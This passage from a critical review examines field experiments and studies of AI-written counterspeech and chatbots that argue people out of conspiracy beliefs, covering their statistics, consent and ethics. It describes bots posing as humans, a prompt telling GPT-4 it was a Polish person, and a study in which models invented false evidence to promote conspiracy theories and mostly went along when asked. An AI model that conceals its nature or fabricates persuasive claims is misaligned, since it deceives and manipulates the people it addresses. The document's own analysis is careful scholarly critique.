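| Replies to other tweets, at least 100 new views | 0.0379 | 0.0319 | −16% | 0.148 |

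The main result, in the first row, is a fall from about 3.5 likes per hundred views to 2.7. It is the only statistically significant result of the four, and the fall shrinks to 8% among the tweets that more people saw. The researchers suggest that one reply makes less difference under a popular tweet because many others compete with it. The p-values appear to be one-sided, so the test counted only a fall in engagement as evidence. A two-sided test would roughly double the main result's p-value of 0.027, putting it just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second method gives a smaller p-value, but it treats the average for the answered tweets as if it were known exactly.

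The filtering is a more serious problem. When reviewers rejected a draft for being off-topic, poor or false, the tweet it answered dropped out of the experiment. The control group had no drafts, so reviewers removed only tweets that were not hateful. The model often went off-topic when a tweet relied on a video, an image or a link, so the control group probably kept more such tweets. If these tweets attract more likes per view, some of the 23% comes from the filtering rather than the replies. The two groups did differ in the first row's comparison, where a quarter of the control tweets gained more than about 1,700 views and a quarter of the answered tweets gained more than about 600.

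Even a reliable fall in likes would be little evidence of whether the author regretted the tweet or went on to write more like it. It would be some evidence of what readers thought, though readers can agree with a tweet without liking it. The bot's replies also drew more replies from other users, which rose from 0.0032 to 0.0081 per view among original tweets with at least ten new views, and almost fivefold among tweets that were themselves replies. The researchers did not analyse what these people wrote, so the bot may have prompted them to defend the refugees or to attack them further. Links to the vetted articles increased replies to original tweets but did not reduce likes per view.

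The bot's profile, under the name "The Inclusive Guardian", stated that it was a bot, but the researchers' prompt told GPT-4 that it was not a language model but a Polish person aged around 20 to 30. Someone reading the reply in a thread would have seen casual, human-sounding text under a slightly odd name, and had to open the profile to find the disclosure. The profile did not name the researchers. They had informed a university ethics committee and say they worked under its supervision, but they mention neither consent nor debriefing in their discussion of ethics.

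### Generic and contextualised replies on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, measured what users did after posting hateful content. Between 7 June and 26 July 2024, they searched X for slurs and other keywords, checked the posts by hand, and enrolled 2,778 users without telling them. They later excluded 99 users whose accounts had become private or been suspended and 15 who opted out, leaving 2,664.

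The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. The control group received no reply. Each user in the other four groups received one reply, which either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and was either generic or contextualised. The generic replies came from five prewritten messages for each strategy. One of the warnings was that employers, relatives and friends might see what people post. For the contextualised replies, the researchers gave Meta's Llama 3 70B the hateful post and instructed it to work out why the post was harmful, then write a respectful reply of 30 to 40 words. They gave it no information about the user's history.

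The team then followed each user for two weeks. They recorded whether the user deleted the original post, counted hateful posts among up to 100 new ones, and used a Google tool to measure how the toxicity of the user's posts had changed.

| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
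| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Contextualised empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Contextualised warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Most of the differences in this table could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues found two significant differences from the control group. People who received a generic warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022), and people who received contextualised empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035). Generic empathy also seemed to make deletion less likely, by 2.62 percentage points, but the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). No kind of reply significantly changed toxicity compared with not replying.

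Direct comparisons of contextualised and generic replies produced two further statistically significant results. Users wrote 0.84 more hateful posts after a contextualised warning than after a generic one (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose 2.80 points more after contextualised empathy than after generic empathy (p = 0.048). The raw toxicity gap in the table is almost seven points, so much of it probably reflects differences between the users that existed before the replies.

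The other results at most suggest a direction. For example, the slightly higher deletion rate after generic warnings is no evidence that warnings make people delete posts (p = 0.608). Even the significant results call for caution, because the researchers made eighteen such comparisons and about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. None would remain significant under the strictest correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. The difference between the two kinds of warning also stopped being significant (p = 0.107) when the analysis treated paying subscribers separately. Overall, there is weak evidence that the model-written replies did harm and no significant evidence that they helped.

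### Why a prewritten warning did better

Bär and colleagues suggest that people recognised the contextualised replies as machine-written and either felt deceived or disliked receiving empathy from a machine. They did not ask anyone whether they had noticed. Obermaier and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as if it had shown that inauthentic or deceptive replies provoked the backlash.

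Other evidence on this explanation is mixed. In *Threat and Remedy*, Rieger and Haim (2026) describe experiments with 809 participants, who were more willing to engage with AI-written counterspeech when they weren't told its source. But when Cima and colleagues had people rate replies to toxic Reddit comments, they rated the most artificial-sounding replies the most persuasive. These raters had not written the comments themselves, and they may have been judging what a good moderator sounds like.

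In the experiment on X, people wrote all the generic replies and a model wrote all the contextualised ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of context with the effect of authorship. Separating the two effects would have required two more groups, one with generic messages from the model and one with contextualised messages from people.

The messages also differed in what they told the reader. Most of the generic warnings gave advice about the reader's own future, which the reader could accept without admitting to anything. The instructions for the contextualised warnings required the model to explain why the post was harmful, so the published examples begin by telling the poster what is wrong with it. People who have just been publicly corrected may be more inclined to defend what they said. This would explain the result even if nobody noticed that the replies were automated, although the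 researchers did not test it either.

The experiments used GPT-4, from March 2023, and Llama 3, from April 2024, and today's models write much less formulaically. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 finding that AI out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters shows how much models have improved, but those were conversations with willing participants, in which the model could respond to objections. A better model would still have only 40 words to change the mind of someone who did not want to hear from it. Rieger and Haim, reviewing the field in September 2026, still relied on the 2024 experiment for evidence of how fully automated replies affect real users, and concluded that the promise of automated counterspeech exceeds the evidence.

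More recent field tests have mostly used other kinds of message. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned four counterspeech strategies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Asking senders to take the perspective of the people they had attacked reduced their xenophobic posts over the next four weeks, while simple disapproval had weaker effects. In Nigeria, researchers ran a 20-week campaign of friendly celebrity videos on X, in a randomised experiment with 73,136 users who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. Hate content fell by 2.5% to 5.5% during the campaign, and about three quarters of the reduction lasted another four months. These results suggest that counterspeech can work on X, but they do not show that a language model improves it.

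Neither experiment included bystanders' opinions. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent, and asked them about a chatbot called Civilbot. Participants generally found the bot credible, but its shallow reasoning made it less persuasive. It sometimes encouraged them to join in, but at other times they felt it had already replied for them. If a platform automates counterspeech, fewer people could therefore object to hate speech themselves.

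### Whether accepting the terms of service is consent

For the 2024 experiment, the researchers built accounts that would pass as ordinary users. They gave the accounts unisex English names, created them at least three months in advance, and regularly posted neutral remarks from them, such as comments about a sunset. People operated the accounts and checked every reply, but the researchers did not tell the recipients that they were in a study or that a model had written some of the messages.

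Bär and colleagues argue that users had given informed consent to receive public replies by accepting X's terms of service, under which other users may reply to them. This is reasonable as a claim about receiving replies, but users had agreed to replies from other users. The generic replies nearly fit that description, since a person had written the message and a person posted it, though the person posting was a researcher posing as a passer-by. The contextualised replies fit it less well, because agreeing to hear from other users does not obviously include agreeing to hear from a model through an account designed to hide the model's role.

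The researchers also profiled users. They collected up to 100 posts from before the reply and 100 from after it, scored them for hate and toxicity, and recorded details such as the age of the account. This was much less intrusive than guessing someone's ethnicity or politics, and none of it shaped the replies. Still, the clause about replies does not cover this profiling, because users in the control group received no reply, yet the researchers classified them as having written hateful posts and tracked what they wrote next.

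Ticking a box when joining Twitter years earlier was not consent to an experiment, because users learned nothing from it about the study's purpose, procedure or risks.

The researchers would have done better to argue for a waiver of consent. One polite reply carries little risk to its recipient, and asking hateful posters for permission to try to reform them would probably have spoiled the result. But the risk did not fall only on the subjects. If a contextualised warning leads someone to write more hateful posts, the people those posts attack are harmed, and nobody asked for their consent either. This risk was foreseeable, since Bär and colleagues cite earlier evidence that counterspeech can escalate hostility.

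The study had real but limited safeguards. An ethics board at LMU Munich approved it, and the researchers checked each reply for tone, bias and cultural sensitivity, but not for whether the account misled anyone. Afterwards they sent users a debriefing that explained the goals and methods, gave contact addresses and offered to delete their data. This is much better than leaving forum moderators to tell users, as the Zurich team did. But a person who received a reply in early June heard nothing for at least seven weeks, and opting out could remove their data but not undo the reply. Only 15 people, about half of one percent, opted out. Perhaps few people minded, or few read an unexpected message from a stranger.

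### Whether a good aim justifies concealment

A defender of covert replies could argue that the people under attack never consented to the hateful post, and that its author has little standing to complain about a polite objection. Human counterspeakers often use pseudonyms to avoid retaliation, and few people call that manipulation. If disclosing that a reply is automated also makes people less willing to engage, the label may protect the feelings of hateful posters but leave their victims worse off.

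This is a good defence of objecting to hate speech, but not of misleading people about who is objecting. A stranger's disapproval has force partly because it shows how ordinary people see the post. The effectiveness of Munger's bots depended on their invented race and follower count, so their influence came partly from false beliefs. A pseudonymous volunteer who hides a name still really disapproves, but an operator running hundreds of accounts can make disapproval look far more common than it is. Readers will then misjudge what other people think, even if every sentence in the replies is true.

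The message can also mislead. Warning someone of a real danger appeals to their judgement, but exaggerating the danger manipulates them. Bär and colleagues publish an exchange in which a user called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite. Llama, which had been instructed to mention personal and professional consequences, warned of "potential legal repercussions". Legal trouble over that insult is far-fetched, at least in the United States. The post may not have been hate speech in the usual sense, which requires an attack on someone for belonging to a group.

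Mistakes of this kind weaken the defence further, because someone who writes a harmless post has done nothing to forfeit honest treatment. Without its human reviewers, the Polish bot would have sent 238 replies to people whose tweets were not hateful, including people complaining about grain. An operator who automates the process to save labour would lose the human review that caught these errors.

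A defence based on good results also requires evidence that the results were good. In the 2024 experiment, only generic warnings written by people significantly reduced hateful posts. The warning that employers might read a post is equally true whoever gives it, so it might work just as well from a labelled account. Bär and colleagues think the messenger's identity matters for warnings too, but they did not vary it. The Polish bot disclosed that it was a bot, at least in its profile, so if its effect was real, full concealment was unnecessary there.

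Concealment can also harm the people who do this work honestly. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people more familiar with X were more likely to think that accounts they disagreed with were bots. Each covert campaign that is exposed gives hateful posters a better reason to dismiss the next human who objects as a bot. Podolak and colleagues warn that somebody could also use the same tools to discredit true information. An operator who does that will usually believe, or at least claim, that the cause is good.

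Calls for disclosure predate both experiments. In Axios' *Fighting hate with AI-powered retorts* (2019), William Wang, a computer scientist who had worked on an early automated system, said he believed bots would have to disclose that they were bots at the start. Rieger and Haim treat disclosure of AI authorship as a minimum standard. Obermaier and colleagues ask how much human involvement would make a label unnecessary. That is difficult to decide for the accounts on X, because a model drafted the text but a person approved and posted it. An accurate label could have described this process and named the university. As in the Zurich experiment, comparison with a group that received labelled replies would have shown what effect the concealment had.

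## Replies written from a user's posting history

Cima and colleagues gave a model the recipient's posting history and had it tailor the reply to that person. Neither of the automated systems on X used anything that recipients had written elsewhere. The researchers worked with old Reddit comments and never posted the replies, so they deceived no commenter and could not observe whether anyone's behaviour changed. But they could compare many versions of the system and see which information seemed to improve a reply.

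### What goes into a reply

Most counterspeech systems write a reply from the toxic comment alone. Cima and colleagues add context, which they write as

m̂ᵢ₊₁ = G(mᵢ, Cᵢ)

where mᵢ is the toxic comment, Cᵢ is the context, G is the generator and m̂ᵢ₊₁ is the reply, the next message in the thread. Their generator was Llama 2 13B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Every prompt told it that it was the moderator of a subreddit, had come across a comment that "exhibits hate speech", and should write a brief, respectful response.

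The context could include earlier messages in the thread and either ten of the commenter's past comments or the summary of twenty. Prompts that included any of this history also contained an instruction to use it to understand the person's style.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. They used three datasets. MultiCONAN pairs hateful statements with counter-arguments. The second contains 2,974 Reddit comments with human-written interventions in reply. The third contains about 7,500 ordinary comments and replies from political subreddits, included to teach the model how people talk there. Combining these options produced 36 configurations.

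Each configuration answered the same 128 comments from five subreddits about American politics. The researchers chose comments that scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, and dropped authors with fewer than twenty comments to draw on. Perspective defines toxicity as language likely to make someone leave a discussion, which is much broader than hate speech. Most of the 128 comments were obscene or insulting, so the prompt often overstated what their authors had done wrong.

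### What the raters preferred

The 36 configurations produced 4,608 replies, too many for people to rate, so Cima and colleagues used automatic scores to pick six configurations. They added a generic baseline with no context and no fine-tuning, and took the twenty most typical replies from each. One group of 2,444 crowdworkers saw only the toxic comment and the reply. A second group of 2,353 also saw the subreddit's name, the previous message and a summary of the commenter.

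The last two columns of the table cover all 128 replies from each configuration, not only those that people rated.

| Fine-tuning data | Context in the prompt | Ratings against the baseline | No moderating act | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | – | 0% | 0% |
| None | Earlier messages | Similar or better | 0% | 0% |
| None | Earlier messages and ten past comments | Similar or better | 0% | 0% |
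| Counter-arguments, ordinary Reddit replies | None | Worse | 80.5% | 13.3% |
| Reddit interventions | Ten past comments | Worse | 35.9% | 5.5% |
| Counter-arguments, Reddit interventions | Ten past comments | Worse | 65.6% | 3.1% |
| Counter-arguments, ordinary Reddit replies | Earlier messages and ten past comments | Worse | 90.6% | 8.6% |

In the first group, the configuration with both earlier messages and past comments beat the baseline on adequacy as counterspeech and on how likely the reply seemed to persuade the toxic comment's author to return more civilly. It did not significantly beat the baseline on relevance, truthfulness or steering the wider conversation. In the second group, the configuration with only the earlier messages scored significantly higher on persuading the author. The one with past comments stood out mainly because its replies seemed to fit their context better.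 All four fine-tuned configurations did worse than the baseline on almost everything, although raters tended to find their replies more human.

These results are weak evidence that reading someone's history helps. The researchers compared each configuration with the baseline, but they did not compare the version that used past comments with the otherwise identical version that didn't. The replies that used past comments were also longer, averaging 74 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 59 without them, and raters may have preferred a fuller answer. As in the Zurich experiment, reading people's history was the most intrusive part of the method, and it was not shown to have a benefit of its own.

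Raters also barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.004. A study with thousands of raters can still detect small average differences between configurations, but those averages are little help in choosing a reply for a particular person, which is the purpose of personalisation.

Above all, the raters were guessing how a reply would affect somebody else, and none reported a change in their own views. An onlooker may well admire a reply that its recipient finds patronising. In an earlier version of the work, *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2025) called the result "the first success at generating effective contextualized counterspeech". The 2026 version more carefully describes the ratings as evidence of perceived persuasive potential, and cites the field experiment on X in which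 contextualised replies appeared to backfire.

A simulation produced a more favourable result for personalisation. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) had a model play thirty social media users, each with an assigned age, race, income, sexual orientation, political leaning and personality. They ran the same conversations with and without moderation, which isolated the effect of the messages. Messages tailored to these profiles reduced toxicity more than a standard message did. But the same model played the users and wrote the messages, and it worked from profiles that were complete and correct by construction. An operator would have to guess at much of a real user's profile, and the user might resent being profiled.

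### Why the automatic scores disagreed

Cima and colleagues based several of their automatic scores on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share. They measured relevance as a reply's overlap with the toxic comment, and one form of personalisation as its overlap with the user's past messages. For adaptation, they subtracted the overlap with the baseline's replies from 1, so a reply could score highly just by differing from them. A separate readability score favoured short words and sentences.

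A configuration can rank well on automatic measures and still produce nonsense. When one commenter joked that the names Obama and Osama differ by the letters B and S, a fine-tuned configuration replied, "I think you're confusing 'BS' with 'BS'." That configuration had the best overall automatic ranking of all those that combined the user's history with conversational or community context. The two configurations that people rated highest had the worst automatic rankings in their categories.

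The raters seem to have rewarded replies that sounded recognisably like a moderator, even artificial ones, and the scores did not measure how artificial a reply sounded. About 90% of the replies from models without fine-tuning contained at least one stock moderation phrase.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Between the automatic and human rankings, it was −0.05 for the first group of raters and −0.43 for the second. With only seven configurations, both figures could be due to chance, but they give no reason to trust the automatic scores. This also casts doubt on the selection, because those scores decided which configurations people saw. Raters saw no version that used a summary of the user, so the quality of those versions remains unknown.

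### Failures an operator would have to answer for

Cima and colleagues counted a reply as containing a moderating act only if it asked the commenter to do something, appealed to a norm or opened with an instruction. By that definition, 90.6% of the replies from one fine-tuned configuration contained none. A typical reply was "I think it's more about the color than anything else." The definition is narrow, since a good factual rebuttal need not tell anyone how to behave. But about 41% of this configuration's replies were also fragmentary, under ten tokens long or partly copied from the comment, and 8.6% were themselves toxic. It answered a grim joke about murdered children by writing that if "we didn't kill them" they would grow up to vote for Democrats.

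The toxic and unmoderating replies came from the fine-tuning rather than the extra context, since the same prompt produced none when the model had not been fine-tuned. Training on MultiCONAN had taught the model to rebut a statement without addressing the person who made it. The ordinary Reddit replies, about 19% of which were toxic, had taught it to talk like other users. An operator using a current model would probably put the context in the prompt, as in the better configurations, and see far fewer of these failures.

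Similar failures could go unnoticed in newer systems. An operator who chose a configuration by its automatic scores could easily have chosen this one. The human ratings would not have exposed the toxic replies either, because the researchers had selected typical replies, and none of the 140 that people saw was toxic. At a rate of 8.6%, an operator sending a thousand replies a day would send 86 toxic ones, and a good average does not help the people who receive them. A toxicity filter would stop most of those but not the far larger number of replies that are simply ineffective. To answer for each message, an operator has to examine the worst replies as well as the typical ones.

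The failure indicators missed some mistakes. When one commenter wrote, "Forgot about that idiot haha," one of the two best configurations, which had been given the earlier messages, generated a request not to use derogatory language about the residents of Saskatchewan. Conversely, a fine-tuned configuration's reply to someone who had sworn about political reconciliation was that it did not see how the statement was hateful. Cima and colleagues list that reply as a failure, but it describes the comment more accurately than the prompt did.

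### Profiling people in order to correct them

Cima and colleagues defend their use of posting histories by saying that the comments were public and that they wanted only topics and writing style. They told the model not to infer age, gender or other personal information, but only in the prompt that produced summaries. The better-rated version used ten raw comments from anywhere on Reddit, without that instruction, so if one mentioned an illness or a debt, the model could use it. The fact that the comments were public does not settle whether using them was acceptable, just as it did not for the van driver's posts to other drivers. Thousands of strangers read summaries of the commenters, who, unlike the raters, had not given informed consent.

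Cresci, Trujillo and Fagni (2022) made the original, more ambitious proposal for personalised moderation in *Personalized Interventions for Online Moderation*. They suggested profiling users' personalities and "social vulnerabilities", then predicting which intervention would work best on each person. They warned that some actors might use such methods to manipulate people instead of persuading them. That risk is hard to remove because the method itself looks for people's vulnerabilities.

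Personalisation also means treating people differently for the same conduct. Cresci and colleagues compare it to personalised medicine, and point out that when Twitter sent everyone the same warning about toxic posts, some users became more toxic, which is a good reason to vary the message. But unlike most patients, people who break a forum's rules have rarely asked for help and may not share the moderator's aim. They can also reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of moderation of Arabic posts on Facebook, cites research finding that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans were moderated more often than other users. A system that profiles everyone it moderates would also profile these groups more often. An operator could reduce the unfairness by varying only the wording and keeping the rule, the severity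 and any penalty the same.

Another aim was to match the user's writing style. In the 2025 version, Cima and colleagues say that personalisation can build rapport and trust and reduce defensiveness. Using words a person understands is ordinary courtesy, but copying their manner so that they lower their guard gives them no reason to change their mind and comes closer to manipulation. The model hardly managed to match the user's style. Similarity rose from 0.519 for the baseline to 0.535 with earlier messages and past comments, on a scale where 1 means that two writing styles have the same profile.

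The researchers also treat sounding artificial as a defect, partly because people might feel manipulated or dismissed if they notice that a machine is replying. Making the reply sound human hides the machine without addressing why people would feel that way. Natural prose is harmless when the reply is clearly labeled as AI-written, but disguise seems unnecessary, since the most artificial-sounding replies were rated highest. The prompt also makes the model write as a moderator, so unless the reply states its status, the recipient cannot tell whether it is an official warning.

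The design also includes no way to contest a reply. When a moderator removes a post, its author can at least point to a decision and appeal. A reply removes nothing, but it can publicly treat its recipient as hateful because of a classifier's mistake. *Who Should Set the Standards?* describes contestability as giving users a way to influence how moderation decisions are made and to appeal unfair ones. To make automated replies contestable, the operator would have to identify itself, disclose what it took from the person's history and be able to withdraw the message. In the 2026 version's ethics section, Cima and colleagues recommend disclosing AI involvement, human review, limits on profiling, audits, and ways for users and communities to contest or opt out, but they did not build or test any of these.

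### A bot, a reviewer or a writing aid

A fully automatic bot is the cheapest arrangement and the hardest to justify. The operator alone chose to send the messages, but none of its staff have read them, so it learns of a mistake only if someone complains. In a report for the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, Obermaier and colleagues, a group of twenty researchers and practitioners, list as advantages that a bot has unlimited patience and that people may find it less judgemental than a human. But they warn that large numbers of automated messages could drown out genuine conversation.

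Human review before sending would catch the worst failures. Reviewers of the Polish bot on X stopped hundreds of unsuitable drafts. But reviewers catch only the problems they look for, and the reviewers in Zurich approved invented life stories. Reviewers may also defer to the AI. Obermaier and colleagues cite evidence that people trust AI recommendations even when they know AI makes mistakes. To check a personalised reply, a reviewer would need to see the thread and the profile as well as the draft, and have the time and authority to reject it. Even then, the disapproval in the reply would come from the operator, not from a member of the forum.

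A person who objects to a post can also write the reply themselves with a model's help. Schmidt and Koch (2026) built a browser extension for this, described in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*. The user pastes in a comment, must add an idea or some wording of their own, and says whether they are a direct target, a member of the targeted group or an ally. Llama 3.3 70B then offers three suggestions, and the user can edit one, copy it and decide whether to post it. The extension does not search for hateful posts or collect anything about the people who wrote them.

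Schmidt and Koch tested the extension on ten people aged 23 to 32, whom they recruited through their own networks. Each wrote replies to three hateful statements unaided, then answered the same statements with the extension. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities, especially empathy, which rose from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5. However, the raters agreed little with one another, and everyone used the extension second, after practising. No one posted a reply on a real platform, so the study is evidence about the experience of writing replies, not their effect on readers.

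Several participants linked their sense of responsibility to contributing an idea, choosing the text and editing it. One said, "I did feel like I'm the one carrying the whole responsibility for that statement". This is an advantage over a bot, because a person holds the opinion, chose to express it and can answer if the recipient objects. The recipient may not know that a model helped, but is right to think that a person disapproves.

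The developer still shares the responsibility, because it shapes what users can easily say. Schmidt and Koch wrote a prompt that put its guidelines, including empathy for the hateful speaker, above the user's wishes. Some participants wanted to be angry or sarcastic, and one objected to the stock phrase about understanding where someone is coming from: "No, I don't understand." A tool that softens everyone's replies in the same way can weaken the voices of the people under attack, even though they choose to use it.

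The extension also slowed writing. Average time per reply rose 54%, from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, and nine of the ten participants took longer. At that rate, a thousand replies would take people about 65 hours. Schmidt and Koch suggest that easier access to help might still lead more people to start writing, but they did not test this.

Obermaier and colleagues favour a "machine-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which the model supports a person's judgement but does not replace it. They also want independent audits, a formal role for civil society organisations in regulation, and easy access for users to the data platforms hold about them. They suggest that users could also see how a platform's AI evaluates their posts, which would help them contest mistaken labels.

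Obermaier and colleagues' recommendations are in tension. They value AI because people cannot answer hateful posts fast enough, but a writing aid gives up much of that speed. As a compromise, they suggest that AI could help with factual and calming replies while people provide empathy and solidarity. The studies here only partly support that division. The writing aid's ratings improved most for empathy, although some participants disliked the result, and Cima and colleagues' raters preferred formulaic replies to more human-sounding ones. Neither study asked the people who would have received the replies. Obermaier and colleagues also acknowledge that prompting users to intervene shifts the burden from platforms to users, including those whom the hateful posts attack.

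## A chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy beliefs, and rival accounts of manipulation

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, let people argue back and then asked them what they believed, which none of the counterspeech studies did. Each participant told a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and the chatbot responded to those reasons. The experiments, published in *Science*, are the best-known evidence that a model can talk people out of an entrenched belief. They are also a difficult case for theories of manipulation, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to change people's minds, but it did so mainly with facts.

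### Answering a believer's own reasons

Psychologists have often explained conspiracy beliefs as meeting a need, such as control or certainty. If so, evidence should do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a single prepared rebuttal can miss what matters to either of them.

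Participants described a theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who leaned towards belief, then randomly assigned about 60% to discuss the theory with the model and the rest to discuss a neutral topic with it. They gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was unsupported. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated their belief again. The model tailored its replies only to what participants had just written for it to answer, and had no access to their posting history or guesses about their traits.

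The conversation about the theory lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second, roughly a fifth of people's starting belief in each case. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, while nearly three quarters still leaned towards believing it. In the control group, 2.4% ended below the midpoint. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to them.

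The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. Few persuasion experiments find effects that fade so little. If we assume that the 14% who did not reply had fully returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points.

The published figures contained errors. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that a code-merging mistake added extra rows to the public dataset and that the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy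 theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The errors are therefore a reason to doubt the precise figures but not the overall finding.

Participants had passed a consent screen that said taking part was voluntary and that the researchers might share their data with identifying details removed. The researchers also told them they were talking to an AI, although earlier work suggested that people are less receptive to persuasion from a machine. Neither the Zurich researchers nor Bär and colleagues told their subjects any of this beforehand.

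### What the effect depends on

To find out what made the conversation work, the same three researchers tested eight versions of it on 1,297 people (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025, *Just the facts*). The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when the AI offered information without otherwise trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. It disappeared only when they had the AI try to persuade without counterevidence.

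It is less clear whether the speaker's identity matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no significant difference. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with theories about COVID-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when the researchers told them they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

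Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Suspicious people may also be harder to persuade, so the exclusion could have widened the gap, although the excluded people started with similar beliefs to the rest. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when their health is at stake, and that attitudes to chatbots have become more negative since the earlier study. If they are right, an operator can gain a good deal by hiding that a chatbot is talking, at least on some topics.

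If the conversations work through evidence, they should be less effective when there is little evidence to give. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking to the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. It also lowered belief more than a plain list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model argued less from facts than it does about older theories, asked more questions and more often urged people to wait for evidence.

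The later effects were mixed. Two months after the Trump conversations, there was a second attempt on Trump's life. Participants who had debated the first attempt with the model had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk conversations, the researchers found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a church, though general conspiracy belief was 3.3 points lower.

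The method has worked on other subjects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar result in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Many of these studies share authors, so the experiments by Ballot and colleagues and at Dartmouth are especially valuable as evidence.

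Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, think ratings before and after a chat don't capture enough about persuasion. They read the 2024 transcripts and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted, some by treating the chatbot as gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. The random assignment still shows that the conversations caused the average change, but an average can hide people who leave a conversation more suspicious of both the chatbot and whoever is behind it.

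### Arguing people into conspiracy beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment, but had the model argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. This is the later version of the study whose consent form, mentioned in connection with the Zurich experiment, warned of inaccurate information. Across four experiments, the researchers recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 could take part. The model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments the prompt allowed it to invent evidence for either side.

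| Model | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, standard, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

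When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as good at raising belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it. The safeguards on the standard version made almost no difference, because it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to. In the experiments with these two versions, participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against them. When all four experiments were pooled, the model that argued against conspiracies got the higher ratings.

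The averages conceal a difference in how common large shifts were. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants in the last experiment also wrote mock social media posts. Arguments against a theory made people much less willing to share posts supporting it, while arguments for it had little effect on what they would share, even when their private belief rose. That gap is some evidence that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

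#### Correcting people afterwards

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy then read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A new instance of GPT-4o, given the full transcript, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began at 49% confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after talking to the chatbot, and finished at 10%.

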